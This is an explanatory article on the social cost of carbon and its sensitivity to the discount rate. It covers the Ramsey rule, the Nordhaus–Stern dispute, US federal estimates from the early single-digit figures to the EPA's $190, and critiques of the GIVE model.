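# The social cost of carbon and its dependence on the discount rate

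## What the social cost of carbon measures and how discounting sets it

The social cost of carbon is the present value, in dollars, of the damage done by one additional tonne of carbon dioxide (CO2) emitted in a given year. Economists estimate it with integrated assessment models, which link the economy, emissions, warming and damage. Governments use it to put a money value on changes in emissions when they assess a fuel economy standard, a power station or a heating system for a public building. Most of the damage from a tonne emitted today lies decades or centuries ahead, so the estimate depends heavily on the discount rate, which is the yearly percentage by which future costs and benefits are marked down, after inflation, to compare them with those today. Official US figures have ranged from about $1 to about $190 a tonne, and the discount rate accounts for much of that spread.

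In principle, the social cost of carbon covers every effect of the extra tonne, good and bad. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) lists farm output, health, flood damage, energy systems, conflict, migration and ecosystem services. Each harm is valued at what the people who suffer it would pay to avoid it. Milder winters cut heating bills, and that saving is subtracted from the total. In practice, the estimates still omit wildfires and biodiversity loss, as the economist Brian Prest notes in *Adopting the Social Cost of Carbon for State Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026). Omitting a harm amounts to pricing it at zero, so the EPA thinks its own numbers are probably too low.

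### What the figure is for

The main use is in benefit-cost analysis, which sets everything a policy gains against everything it costs. US federal agencies have had to do this for their regulations since 1981, as Rennert, Kingdon and Prest (2019), in *Social Cost of Carbon 101*, recount. The climate part of the sum is one multiplication:

climate benefit = tonnes of CO2 avoided × social cost of carbon

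If a policy adds emissions, the same product goes on the cost side.

Prest gives an example in which including the social cost of carbon changes the decision. A state agency must choose one of three heating systems that do the same job. Option A costs $400 and emits 2 tonnes of CO2, option B costs $500 and emits 1 tonne, and option C costs $800 and emits none. Without a carbon cost, A is cheapest. At $190 a tonne, A's total rises to $780 and B's to $690 while C's stays at $800, so B is cheapest. A is cheapest at any value below $100 a tonne, B between $100 and $300, and C above $300.

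Policies affect emissions over several years, and the value per tonne rises with the year of emission. An analyst therefore multiplies each year's avoided tonnes by that year's value, then discounts the yearly benefits to the present at the same rate used to calculate the social cost of carbon. Methane and other greenhouse gases need their own values because they differ from CO2 in how strongly they warm the planet and how long they stay in the atmosphere.

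The social cost of carbon is an estimate of harm, whereas a carbon tax is a charge that a legislature sets and emitters pay. A permit price emerges from trading when a government caps total emissions and firms buy and sell the right to emit. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich market economies, treats the social cost of carbon as a guide to the best carbon price, which a government can then put into practice through a tax or a permit system. The reasoning is that a firm facing a charge equal to the damage will cut emissions wherever cutting costs less than the damage would. Some carbon tax bills in the US Congress have used the federal estimate for this purpose, but Columbia's Center on Global Energy Policy notes that governments set tax rates in many other ways too.

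Actual carbon prices bear little relation to recent damage estimates. The World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026) counted 87 carbon pricing policies, which together cover just over 29% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. The average price was nearly $21 a tonne.

### From one tonne to a stream of damage

The calculation has four steps. Rennert, Errickson and colleagues (2022), for example, worked through them with their GIVE model in *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*.

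1. **Project population, income and emissions.** The projections run to 2300, and since nobody can know that far ahead, the team drew 10,000 different futures instead of relying on one. In the median projection, world population peaks at 11 billion around 2130 and falls to 7.3 billion by 2300. Median growth in income per head averages 0.88% a year over the whole period.

2. **Run a climate model twice.** The first run follows the projected emissions. The second is identical except for an extra pulse of CO2 in one chosen year. Subtracting one temperature path from the other isolates the warming that the pulse adds. A single tonne would be too small for the model to register, so modellers use a larger pulse and express the result per tonne.

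3. **Turn the extra warming into yearly damage.** This is the job of the damage function, the equation that converts warming into a dollar loss. GIVE has separate ones for farming, for deaths from heat and cold, for energy use in buildings and for sea-level rise. The difference between the two runs gives a stream of extra damage, year by year.

4. **Discount and add up.** The modeller converts each year's extra damage to its present value in the year of the emission and sums the results. The average over all 10,000 futures is the social cost of carbon.

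The fourth step affects the result so much because CO2 stays in the air for a long time. Unlike methane, which breaks down in the air through chemical reactions, CO2 moves slowly into plants, soils and the ocean. According to Duke University's *Carbon Dioxide Residence Time in the Atmosphere* (2023), about half of a given year's emissions has typically left the air after 30 years, and the rest takes much longer. In *Assessing the lifetime of anthropogenic CO2*, Kaufhold, Willeit and colleagues (2025) simulated 100,000 years of the carbon cycle. In their simulations, three quarters of the added CO2 had left the air between 197 and 1,820 years after the peak concentration, and this took longer when total emissions were larger. About 4% remained after 100,000 years.

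The warming from CO2 lasts even longer than the gas itself. According to the EPA, the extra warmth from a pulse of most greenhouse gases peaks within a few years and then fades, but the warmth from a pulse of CO2 persists for centuries. The heating effect of the CO2 weakens as the gas leaves the air, but the ocean also absorbs less and less heat from the atmosphere, and in time this second change outpaces the first. The economy exposed to the warming is also likely to grow. So a tonne emitted today causes damage for a long time, and that damage may well increase each year. The analyst has to decide how much weight to give to damage in the distant future.

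### What discounting does to the stream

Damage of D dollars that falls t years from now has, at a discount rate r, a present value of

PV = D ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ

Because discounting compounds, it reduces distant damages far more than near ones. At a 3% rate, a dollar of damage next year counts for 97 cents today, but a dollar of damage a century from now counts for only about 5 cents.

The table applies four discount rates to a single loss of $100 a hundred years from now and to a stream of annual losses that starts at $2 next year and grows by 1% a year forever. The discounted losses in the stream form a geometric series that sums to 2 ÷ (r − 0.01), where r is the discount rate. The amounts are round numbers chosen for illustration, not estimates of the damage from a tonne of CO2.

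| Discount rate | $100 of damage in 100 years | $2 a year, growing 1% a year for ever | Share of that stream's value arising after year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | $0.12 | $33 | 0.3% |
| 3% | $5.20 | $100 | 14% |
| 2% | $13.80 | $200 | 37% |
| 1.5% | $22.60 | $400 | 61% |

The single loss is nearly 200 times as large at 1.5% as at 7%. The stream is only 12 times as large, because it includes early damage, which discounting at any plausible rate reduces only a little. The stream's value depends on the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate of the damage, so a given change in the discount rate has a larger effect when the rate is lower. Lowering it from 7% to 3% adds $67, while lowering it from 2% to 1.5% adds $200. At 1% or below, the sum is infinite because each year's discounted damage is at least as large as the previous year's, which is a serious problem when discounting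 over many centuries.

*Valuing Climate Damages* (2017), a review by the scientific academies that advise the US government, estimated the yearly damage from one tonne emitted in 2015 under one modelled scenario. The damage rose from roughly 10 cents in 2015 to more than $100 in 2295. At a 2.5% discount rate, a dollar in 2295 is worth just under a tenth of a cent in 2015, so $100 of damage in 2295 adds about as much to the total as the 10 cents in 2015. At 5%, it adds about a hundredth of a cent. The discount rate also determines how far ahead the model needs to run. At 5%, the years up to 2150 capture most of the discounted damage, while at 2.5% even a 300-year horizon may miss a significant part.

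Rennert and colleagues ran GIVE at four near-term discount rates, keeping the science and projections the same. The near-term rate applies to the first years of a calculation, after which the rate changes with economic growth. Their mean estimate was $80 a tonne at 3%, $118 at 2.5%, $185 at 2% and $308 at 1.5%. With these values in the heating example above, option A is cheapest at 3%, B at 2.5% and 2%, and C, by $8, at 1.5%.

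### The Ramsey rule

Economists usually break the discount rate into parts with a formula that goes back to a 1928 paper by the British mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey:

r = ρ + ηg

The first term, ρ, is pure time preference, the part of the discount rate that gives wellbeing less weight merely because it comes later. If ρ is 1%, the same pleasure or pain counts 1% less for each year of delay, regardless of who feels it or how rich they are.

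The second term, ηg, is the yearly rate at which an extra dollar loses its usefulness because people are getting richer. Here g is the yearly growth in consumption per person, and η, the elasticity of marginal utility, measures how fast an extra dollar loses value to people as they become richer. An extra dollar does half as much good for someone twice as rich if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2.

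Take ρ = 1%, η = 1 and g = 2%. The discount rate is then 1% + 1 × 2% = 3%. Over a century of 2% growth people become about 7.2 times as rich, so $100 of damage to them hurts as much as $13.80 of damage would hurt people today. That is the whole effect of growth. Pure time preference then cuts the $13.80 to about $5.10, because a hundred years at 1% reduces the weight on wellbeing to 37% of what it was. (The table has $5.20 at 3%. The small gap arises because the rule adds two rates that strictly ought to multiply.)

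These two cuts rest on different reasons, and a person can accept one and reject the other. The first counts a loss as smaller when the people who bear it are richer, just as many people think a $100 fine falls harder on a poor household than on a rich one. It would apply equally between two people alive today if one were richer than the other. The second counts people's wellbeing for less only because it comes later, so it would apply even if people a century from now were exactly as well off as we are.

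The discount rate alone doesn't show how much of it comes from pure time preference (ρ) and how much from expected growth. With growth at 2%, a ρ of 1% and an η of 1 give a rate of 3%, and so do a ρ of zero and an η of 1.5. If growth stops, the first combination gives 1% and the second gives zero. If consumption shrinks by 1% a year, the first gives zero and the second gives −1.5%, so a dollar lost later counts for more than a dollar lost now because the people losing it are poorer.

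The EPA applied the Ramsey rule separately in each of its simulated futures, after subtracting climate damage from growth, and the resulting discount rate was negative in some years of some runs. Damage in a future with slow growth therefore counts for more in the average than equal damage in one with fast growth, whereas under a single fixed rate, growth would not affect the weighting.

### Market returns or ethical judgement

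The Ramsey rule does not specify where its numbers should come from. The National Academies found that most climate studies use a pure time preference between 0 and 3% and an η between 1 and 4, and commonly assume growth of around 2% a year. The studies do not use every combination of these values, but the implied discount rates in the literature reviewed still ranged from 1.4% to 6%, which is wide given that a change of half a percentage point can double the estimated social cost of carbon.

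One of the two ways to choose a discount rate, the market-based or descriptive approach, infers it from the returns people accept when they save and invest. Its advocates argue that money spent on cutting emissions could have gone into other investments, and that later generations may be worse off if those investments would have earned more. Analysts must still choose which return to use, because businesses earn more on capital before tax than savers receive after tax. US guidance from 2003 put these returns at about 7% and 3%, respectively. In theory, the lower rate is the appropriate one for damage expressed as lost consumption, as in these models, because it is the rate at which consumers trade spending today for spending later.

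The ethical approach, which economists call prescriptive, starts from how much weight a decision-maker ought to give each generation's wellbeing. The analyst chooses ρ and η on those grounds, adds a growth forecast, and accepts the resulting discount rate. Its advocates hold that a choice affecting people centuries apart requires a moral view about them. They can also point out that there is little market evidence of how people trade off money over such long periods, since the longest US Treasury bonds run for 30 years.

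Analysts can use the Ramsey rule with either approach. The EPA used it in 2023 but chose ρ and η so that the formula would reproduce observed interest rates, which makes its method mainly market-based. The market-based approach still involves some ethical judgement. Statisticians can measure growth after the fact, but nobody can observe the right ρ or η for a whole society. According to the National Academies, inferring them from how individuals handle their own savings is itself an ethical judgement.

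## From the first models to single-digit US figures, 1990s to 2020

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, built one of the first integrated assessment models, DICE (Dynamic Integrated Climate and Economy), and presented it in 1990. He won the Nobel prize in economics in 2018 and died on 30 October 2026, aged 85. According to Newsroom America's *Nobel Laureate Economist William Nordhaus Dies at 85* (2026), he helped establish the field of research on how economies and the climate interact.

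DICE treats a cut in emissions as one investment among several. Each year the world divides its output between consumption, ordinary capital such as factories, and emission cuts, while warming reduces later output. The model finds the division that yields the most wellbeing over time. The values of ρ and η therefore determine how much people in the model save, what return their capital earns, and how much they spend on emission cuts. Nordhaus chose values that made these returns resemble those in real markets.

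By 2007 Nordhaus was using a pure time preference of 1.5% and an η of 2. With consumption per person growing at about 2% a year, the Ramsey rule gives a discount rate of 1.5% + 2 × 2% = 5.5%. An earlier version of DICE, which the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta described in *Accounting for well-being* (2006), had an η of 1 and a pure time preference that started at 3% and fell to about 1% over 300 years. At 2% growth, its discount rate starts at 5%. The two versions weight later generations' wellbeing quite differently, yet they give nearly the same discount rate because Nordhaus was aiming to match the market return.

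With discount rates this high, the optimal policy in DICE was modest emissions cuts at first and tighter controls later. The reasoning was that the world should build up its productive capital now and let richer future generations pay for most of the response.

### The Stern Review

Nicholas Stern, then head of the UK Government Economic Service, reached the opposite conclusion in the Stern Review, which the British government published at the end of October 2006. It called for strong and immediate cuts, at a cost of about 1% of world output a year. Stern set η at 1 and pure time preference at 0.1%, solely to allow for the chance that humanity does not survive to receive the benefits. Growth in consumption per person averaged about 1.3% a year, so the discount rate averaged 0.1% + 1 × 1.3% = 1.4%. *Why economic analysis supports strong action on climate change* (Dietz and Stern, 2008) reports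 that growth ranged from 0.9% at the start of the projection to 1.4% in the late 2100s, and the discount rate varied with it.

| | Nordhaus, 2007 | Stern, 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (ρ) | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| Elasticity of marginal utility (η) | 2 | 1 |
| Growth in consumption per person (g) | 2% | 1.3% |
| Discount rate (r) | 5.5% | 1.4% |
| Present value of $100 of damage in 100 years | $0.47 | $24.90 |

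Most of the public argument was about pure time preference, but the difference in it accounts for only 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between the two rates. The other 2.7 points come from differences in η and growth.

Nordhaus also tested how much the discount rate mattered inside his own model, and Dasgupta published the results. The published prices are per ton of carbon, with no dollar year stated, and are converted here to prices per ton of CO2 by dividing by 3.67. The earlier version of DICE, with an η of 1, gave about $3.50. When Nordhaus replaced his pure time preference with Stern's 0.1% and changed nothing else, the price rose nearly twelvefold, to about $41. The Stern Review's own central figure was about $84, and other differences between the models account for the remaining factor of two. A slightly modified DICE with a more alarming worst case gave about $109, more than the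 Stern Review's figure.

### Is a climate investment worth making if others pay more?

The best argument for a market rate is that descendants may gain more from other investments than from emissions cuts. Suppose a government can spend $1 on cutting emissions and so prevent $50 of damage a century from now. At Stern's 1.4%, the prevented damage has a present value of about $12, far more than the project's cost. But $1 invested at 5.5% grows to about $211 over the century. Descendants who inherited that sum could bear the $50 of damage and still have $161 more than if the government had spent the dollar on cutting emissions. On this view, a government that uses a low rate to justify the climate project makes future people poorer.

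This works only if somebody makes the other investment and leaves it alone for a hundred years. If the government turns down the climate project and people spend the dollar on themselves, their descendants get the damage and no fund to pay for it. The fund must also reach the people who are harmed, money must be able to make good what they lose, and the 5.5% return must last. Dietz and Stern point out that severe warming could itself slow growth, in which case an analyst can't take today's growth path, or the discount rate that goes with it, as given.

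They also doubt that market returns are the right measure for the argument, since those returns leave out environmental damage. Above all, the people who trade in markets are alive now and mostly planning for their own lifetimes. Their impatience to consume is a poor guide to how a whole generation should treat people who are not yet born and can't bid in those markets.

Dietz and Stern illustrate the ethical objection with birth dates. At a pure time preference (ρ) of 2%, a person born in 1972 counts twice as much as one born in 2007. Nordhaus's 1.5% gives the same ratio over 47 years instead of 35. Few people would openly defend such a rule. But the objection applies only to ρ, so a critic can accept it in full and still want a much higher discount rate than Stern's, on the grounds that future people will be richer.

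### Dasgupta's objection about saving

Dasgupta was such a critic. He agreed with Stern's 0.1% but called an η of 1 "deeply unsatisfactory", because it asks people today to make large sacrifices for descendants who will probably be much better off. To show this, he imagined an economy without risk in which investment always earns 4% a year. Rearranging the Ramsey rule gives the growth in consumption that people with Stern's values should aim for:

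g = (r − ρ) ÷ η = (4% − 0.1%) ÷ 1 = 3.9%

In the simplest economy of this kind, output is 4% of the capital stock and grows only when people add to that stock. If people saved all their output, the economy would grow by 4% a year. For it to grow by 3.9%, they must save 3.9 ÷ 4 of their output, or 97.5%. Britain's actual saving rate was about 15%, and Dasgupta thought a rate of 97.5% absurd enough to rule out Stern's values.

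Raising η to 2 lowers the implied saving rate to 49%, and raising it to 3 lowers it to about 33%. But Nordhaus's values, a 1.5% rate of pure time preference and an η of 2, give 31% in the same economy, which is still twice what the British saved. The absurdly high rates must therefore come partly from the imaginary economy.

Dietz and Stern made essentially this reply. In Dasgupta's example, growth comes only from saving, whereas in real economies much of it comes from better technology. If capital and output grow together at rate g, and capital earns a return r equal to the discount rate, the saving needed is the fraction g ÷ r of capital's income. In Dasgupta's economy, capital earns all the income. If capital instead earns 30% of income and technology drives growth of 1.3%, a discount rate of 1.4% implies saving 1.3 ÷ 1.4 of that 30%, or about 28% of output, which is high for Britain but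 not absurd.

The reply leaves a different problem, because capital in that economy earns only 1.4%, far less than investors earn in practice. In *Stern, Climate Policy and Saving Rates*, Smith distinguishes two versions of the saving objection. Dasgupta said that people should not save as much as Stern's values imply, while the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman said that they do not save that much. Technical progress answers the first version better than the second. In *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007), Weitzman was sceptical of Stern's very low rate but did not fully side with Nordhaus, arguing that economists are much less sure of the right rate than they tend to assume.

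Dietz and Stern conceded a plausible ethical case for a higher η, but thought 1 to 1.5 the most interesting range. They tested an η of 2 by imagining a transfer from one person to another with a fifth of the income. A dollar is then worth 25 times as much to the poorer person, so transferring it is an improvement even if 96 cents are lost on the way. Governments rarely act as if they accepted losses that large. With an η of 1, the acceptable loss is 80 cents.

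A higher η can weaken or strengthen the case for cutting emissions. It lowers the weight on damage to people who are richer than we are, but raises the weight on futures in which warming leaves people poor. Dasgupta said only further model runs could show which effect is larger, and he faulted the Stern Review for not reporting any. Stern's team added some in a postscript, and Dietz and Stern later gave these results from PAGE, the model behind the review. Each figure is the cost of unchecked climate change as a permanent percentage loss of consumption per person.

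| | Risk of severe outcomes counted | Risk largely ignored |
|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.1%, η = 1 | 10.9% | 3.5% |
| ρ = 1.5%, η = 2 | 1.1% | 0.6% |

Dietz and Stern concluded that neither ethics nor risk alone explains the gap, and the table supports them. The worst outcomes are far in the future, so they add little to the total unless the future has substantial weight. Ethics has the larger effect, however. Changing ρ and η multiplies the loss by about six or ten, while counting risk multiplies it by about two or three.

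The review's defenders also thought the critics focused too much on the model. Dietz, Anderson and colleagues (2007), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, pointed out that only one of the 13 chapters in the review's first half dealt with such models. They mainly argued that spending about 1% of output is a reasonable premium to insure against floods, food shortages and the collapse of ice sheets. That is a serious argument for climate policy, but it does not produce the dollar value per tonne that US regulators would soon need.

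### A court rules out zero

In 2006 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration set fuel economy standards for light trucks. Its benefit-cost analysis gave no money value to the CO2 emissions that the standards would avoid. Environmental groups and several states sued, and in *Center for Biological Diversity v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit sent the rule back to the agency. It accepted that estimates varied widely but held that the value of cutting emissions was "certainly not zero". Federal agencies began to use the social cost of carbon regularly in 2008, following this ruling, according to the *Technical Support Document* (2021) by the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases.

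At first each agency chose its own number. The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon's *Technical Support Document* (2010) lists several:

- The Department of Transportation proposed $7 a tonne for 2011 emissions (2006 dollars), counting damage in the United States only. In a later rule it used $2 for domestic damage and $33 for global damage from 2007 emissions (2007 dollars).
- The Department of Energy used a domestic range of $0 to $20 for 2007 emissions (2007 dollars).
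- The EPA published preliminary global values for 2007 emissions of $40 at a discount rate of about 3% and $68 at about 2% (2006 dollars).

In 2009 the Obama administration set up the Interagency Working Group to agree on common values for the social cost of carbon, since a tonne of CO2 does the same damage whichever department regulates it. The group first issued interim figures based on published studies, then made its own estimates in 2010.

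### How the Working Group reached $21 and then $51

The Working Group ran Nordhaus's DICE and two other models, PAGE and FUND, and gave all three equal weight. Chris Hope developed PAGE in 1991 for European policymakers, and Stern's team had used it too. Richard Tol built FUND in the early 1990s, originally to study international transfers of capital. The models' damage functions differ. In PAGE, damage is a share of each region's output that depends on how warm the region has become. In FUND, it also depends on how fast the temperature is changing. In DICE, warming affects investment as well as consumption.

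The group ran all three models with the same range of population, economic growth and emissions scenarios and the same probabilities for how strongly the climate responds to CO2. It also replaced the modellers' own discounting with three fixed rates, 5%, 3% and 2.5%. The federal estimate therefore used models from both sides of the Stern dispute without using ρ and η, the parameters they had disagreed about.

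The middle rate was close to what savers earn after inflation. The 5% rate allowed for the possibility that climate damage will be worst when the economy is doing well, which would make preventing it less valuable as insurance. The 2.5% rate reflected uncertainty about future interest rates and, in part, the ethical objections to higher ones. Stern's 1.4% was well below this range and Nordhaus's 5.5% slightly above it.

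For each discount rate, the group averaged the results of all the runs. It added a fourth value, the 95th percentile of the results at the 3% rate, to represent unexpectedly severe damage. In 2013 it updated the estimates with newer versions of the three models and kept the same discount rates. The last column of the table gives the updated estimates as of 2016, in 2020 dollars.

| Discount rate | Tonne emitted in 2010, 2010 estimate (2007 dollars) | Tonne emitted in 2020, 2010 estimate (2007 dollars) | Tonne emitted in 2020, later estimate (2020 dollars) |
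|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $5 | $7 | $14 |
| 3% | $21 | $26 | $51 |
| 2.5% | $35 | $42 | $76 |
| 3%, 95th percentile | $65 | $81 | $152 |

The central value rose from $21 to $51 without any change in the discount rate. About $5 of the increase comes from valuing a tonne emitted ten years later, when each tonne does more damage. The newer models raised the estimated damage from the same tonne by about $16, from $26 to $42 in 2007 dollars. The remaining $9 is inflation, since prices rose about 23% between 2007 and 2020.

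Within any one year's estimates, the discount rate has a large effect. Lowering it from 5% to 2.5% raises the later estimate for a tonne emitted in 2020 from $14 to $76, more than fivefold. At a 3% rate, using the 95th percentile instead of the average triples the estimate.

### From $50 to $7 to $1

In March 2017 President Trump disbanded the Working Group and ordered agencies to follow Circular A-4, the White House budget office's 2003 guidance on benefit-cost analysis. The EPA then produced new values from the same three models. Two changes lowered the central value for a tonne emitted in 2020, which the Working Group had put at about $50 in 2018 dollars.

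1. **Domestic scope.** Counting only damage inside the United States, still at 3%, reduced the value to about $7.
2. **A 7% discount rate.** Applying 7% to that domestic damage reduced it to about $1.

Agencies reported both results, which is why the official figure for these years appears as a range of $1 to $7.

The change of scope accounts for $43 of the $49 fall, but this split depends on the order of the steps. Each step divided the value by roughly seven. If the administration had raised the discount rate first, and the US share of damage had stayed about the same, the discount rate would have accounted for $43 and the change of scope for only $6. The two choices therefore had similar proportional effects, and neither alone would have produced a figure near $1.

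To justify its focus on domestic damages, the Trump administration relied on Circular A-4, under which agencies should focus on costs and benefits to US citizens and residents and report effects abroad separately. The principle is reasonable because Americans pay for American regulations through higher prices, and a government that answers to them should be able to show what they get in return.

When the Working Group reviewed these figures in 2021, it objected that the $7 measured only damage on US territory. Harm abroad also reaches Americans, through property they own overseas, trade, tourism, migration and political instability. This objection shows that $7 is too low even on the administration's own principle, though it doesn't show that the right domestic figure is $50.

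The other objection concerns how countries respond to one another. Imagine seven identical countries, where each tonne of CO2 does $7 of damage to each country and costs $20 to avoid. A country that counts only its own damage won't pay $20 to avoid $7 of damage. But if every country cut one tonne, each would pay $20 and avoid $49 of damage, so all seven lose by refusing. A country that counts global damage can ask others to do the same. The benefit to Americans of using the global figure therefore depends on whether other governments cut more when the United States does, which an integrated assessment model can't predict.

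Circular A-4 called for results at discount rates of both 3%, the return to savers, and 7%, the return on private capital before tax, but the Working Group had not used 7%. The case for the higher rate resembles Nordhaus's argument. If a regulation forces companies to spend money they would otherwise have invested at 7%, society loses that return.

But the Working Group held, as the National Academies had, that climate damage should be discounted at the savers' rate. If a rule displaces investment, an analyst can add the lost returns to the rule's cost instead of discounting centuries of damage at 7%. The circular itself recommended additional analysis at lower rates for rules with important effects on later generations. The 7% rate was also higher than the 5.5% that Nordhaus had drawn from market returns to discount climate damage.

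## From $51 to $190 and withdrawal, 2021 to 2026

In January 2021 President Biden re-established the Interagency Working Group, and agencies went back to its central value of $51 while economists prepared a replacement. Resources for the Future, a private research institute in Washington, had begun much of that work after Trump disbanded the group in 2017, rebuilding the calculation as the National Academies had recommended. Rennert and colleagues published the resulting model, GIVE, in 2022, and the EPA based its own new estimates partly on it. Lowering the discount rate from 3% to 2% raised the figure more than any other change.

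### Why 3% became 2%

Real interest rates had fallen far since the White House budget office chose 3% as the savers' rate in 2003. Rennert and colleagues note that 2% matches both the return on safe assets over the previous 30 years and the central answer in a survey of academic economists. Prest links the 2% rate to the yield on ten-year US Treasury bonds. Economists who had always favoured market rates could therefore move to 2% without changing their ethical views.

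The same reasoning would require a higher rate if yields rose for long enough. Ten-year inflation-protected Treasury bonds yielded less than zero in 2021 and about 2% in 2024 and 2025. That rise weakens any market-based case for going below 2%, but it doesn't justify returning to 3%. Even five years of yields at 3% instead of 2% would raise a 30-year average by less than 0.2 percentage points.

The economists Richard Newell, William Pizer and Brian Prest used the Ramsey rule to set discount rates for the centuries after the first decade. They chose ρ and η so that, across many simulated growth paths, the rate averaged 2% over the first ten years and the effective rate then declined as fast as research on uncertain interest rates implies. This gave a ρ of 0.2% and an η of 1.24. With growth of about 1.45% a year, the discount rate is 0.2% + 1.24 × 1.45% = 2%. If growth slows to 0.88%, the median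 long-run average in GIVE's projections, the rate falls to about 1.3%.

The link to growth strongly affects the present value of distant damage. Under this calibration, $100 of damage a century from now has a present value of about $15 if people then are four times as rich as today, and $82 if they are no richer.

These values are close to the 0.1% and 1 that Stern had chosen on ethical grounds, although Newell, Pizer and Prest derived theirs by fitting bond yields. The agreement depends on the near-term rate they target, because fitting a rate of 3% gives a ρ of 0.8% and an η of 1.57. The method therefore doesn't provide independent evidence that people care almost equally about all generations.

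### From $44 to $185

Rennert and colleagues estimated a mean of $185 a tonne at a 2% near-term discount rate from 10,000 runs, 90% of which gave values between $44 and $413. At 3%, the 90% range was $12 to $197.

Deaths from heat and cold account for $90 of the $185, farming for $84, energy use in buildings for $9 and sea-level rise for $2. The farming figure is very uncertain, ranging from a benefit of $23 to a cost of $263, because extra CO2 and warmth help some crops. The sea-level figure is small partly because the worst effects come late, and partly because the model assumes that every stretch of coast adapts in the cheapest way.

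The figure for deaths also depends on an ethical choice. GIVE values a death in the United States at about $10 million in 2020 and scales that value in proportion to income per person. A death in a country with a tenth of US income per person therefore counts for about $1 million.

To find out what had raised the estimate, the team started from the 2016 version of Nordhaus's DICE model and replaced its parts in stages. The last column uses logarithms to compare how much each step multiplied the estimate, so that a step doesn't look bigger just because it came later.

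| Step | Estimate after the step | Share of the dollar rise | Share of the proportional rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE, 2016 version | $44 | | |
| New projections and climate model, 3% near-term rate | $59 | 11% | 20% |
| New damage functions | $80 | 15% | 21% |
| 2% near-term rate | $185 | 74% | 58% |

The rate cut multiplied the estimate by 2.3. It came last, after the other changes had raised the estimate from $44 to $80, so it added $105. If it had come first with the same proportional effect, it would have added about $58, or 41% of the total rise. The 58% share does not depend on the order in this way, but it may still understate the role of discounting, because the first step also replaced DICE's own discounting.

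In a similar comparison with the official $51, which also used a 3% discount rate, the rate cut accounts for about 65% of the proportional rise to $185. Without the cut, better science and broader coverage of damage would have raised the federal figure to about $80.

### The EPA's $190

The EPA published its final estimates in November 2023. It averaged the results of three damage models: a Climate Impact Lab model that estimates damage for areas smaller than countries, a damage function that pools earlier studies, and GIVE. For a tonne emitted in 2020, the averages were $117 at a near-term discount rate of 2.5%, $193 at 2% and $337 at 1.5%, in 2020 dollars. The middle value, rounded to $190, became the headline figure. The corresponding figure for a tonne emitted in 2030 is $230.

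Seven outside experts reviewed the work. In EPA's *Peer Reviewer Comments by Charge Questions* (2023), one of them, Cropper, called it a "huge advance" and noted that it met all the National Academies' short-term recommendations.

The best-known critique came from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute. Frei, Dayaratna and Gae (2025), in *Calculating the "Social Cost of Carbon" with the GIVE Model*, reran GIVE with different assumptions and concluded that officials could obtain almost any figure they wanted. For a tonne emitted in 2030, GIVE's mean estimate at a 2% near-term rate is $219. Ending the calculation after 150 years cut it to $127. Using lower estimates of how strongly the climate responds to CO2 cut it to $80 in one case and $195 in another.

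The runs show that the figure is sensitive, but the alternatives are not equally reasonable. Ending the calculation after 150 years counts all later damage as zero, which is a poor way to represent uncertainty about that damage. Frei and colleagues also favour a 7% discount rate, the long-run return on US shares, but part of that return compensates investors for risk. The rate suits emission cuts only if their payoff is as risky as the stock market's.

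Another run by Rennert and colleagues weakens the charge that the Biden administration picked assumptions to push the figure up. With a fixed 2% discount rate, GIVE's mean for 2020 emissions was $697, more than three times the $185 they found with a rate that follows growth. The mean is higher because some simulated futures are extremely rich and so have far more to lose in dollars, and a fixed rate doesn't adjust for that wealth.

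### Does the discount rate dominate?

Nordhaus's last major revision of DICE supports the view that the discount rate matters most. Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, estimated $66 a tonne under current policies, about a third of the EPA's figure. They started from the same safe return of 2% but added a charge for risk:

near-term rate = 2% + 0.5 × 5% = 4.5%

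The 5% is the extra return that investors get for bearing the risks of the whole economy. The 0.5 is the climate beta, which measures how much the payoff from emission cuts rises and falls with the economy. As with the Working Group's 5% rate, the reasoning is that cuts that pay off mainly in good times are poor insurance. A climate beta of 1 would give Heritage's 7%, and a beta of zero would give 2%.

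Barrage and Nordhaus concede that the evidence for their climate beta is thin. GIVE also accounts for the link between damage and growth, through the Ramsey rule, but it doesn't add a premium taken from the stock market. That premium is much larger than standard economic theory can explain, and disagreement over whether to include it in climate policy decisions accounts for much of the gap between $66 and $185.

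When Barrage and Nordhaus replaced their risk-adjusted rate with constant rates, their results were close to the others. A dash means that the source gives no comparable figure for that rate.

| Discount rate | DICE, 2023 version (constant rate, 2019 dollars) | GIVE (near-term rate, 2020 dollars) | EPA (near-term rate, 2020 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $32 | – | – |
| 3% | $87 | $80 | – |
| 2.5% | – | $118 | $117 |
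| 2% | $176 | $185 | $193 |
| 1.5% | – | $308 | $337 |
| 1% | $485 | – | – |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the models are not independent. GIVE is one of the three models in the EPA's average, and all three columns rely on versions of the same simple climate model. The DICE estimate also depends on damage, rising from $66 to $124 when damage was about three times as severe.

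The discount rate has a smaller role in the wider literature. *Trends and biases in the social cost of carbon* (Tol 2025) compares estimates published between 1980 and 2023. Its results are in 2010 dollars per tonne of carbon, converted here to dollars per tonne of CO2. (The paper's abstract gives $700–900 per tonne of CO2 instead of about $55–68 because it multiplies by 3.67 instead of dividing.) Raising pure time preference by one percentage point lowers the estimate by about $31. Assuming that 2.5°C of warming costs an extra 1% of world income raises it by only about $5, but assuming that warming slows economic growth, rather than only reducing output, raises it by about $72.

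Pure time preference, η and the year of publication together explain only about 10% of the variation between published estimates. Tol's main regression fits a straight line, which can't capture how steeply the social cost of carbon rises at low discount rates, so 10% probably understates their importance. Even so, most of the variation must come from other choices. In a second paper, *Meta-emulation* (Tol, 2025), he compared the assumptions in 446 papers with surveys of experts and found that the assumed rates of pure time preference were too high. This alone makes the median estimate about $6 to $25 per tonne of CO2 too low.

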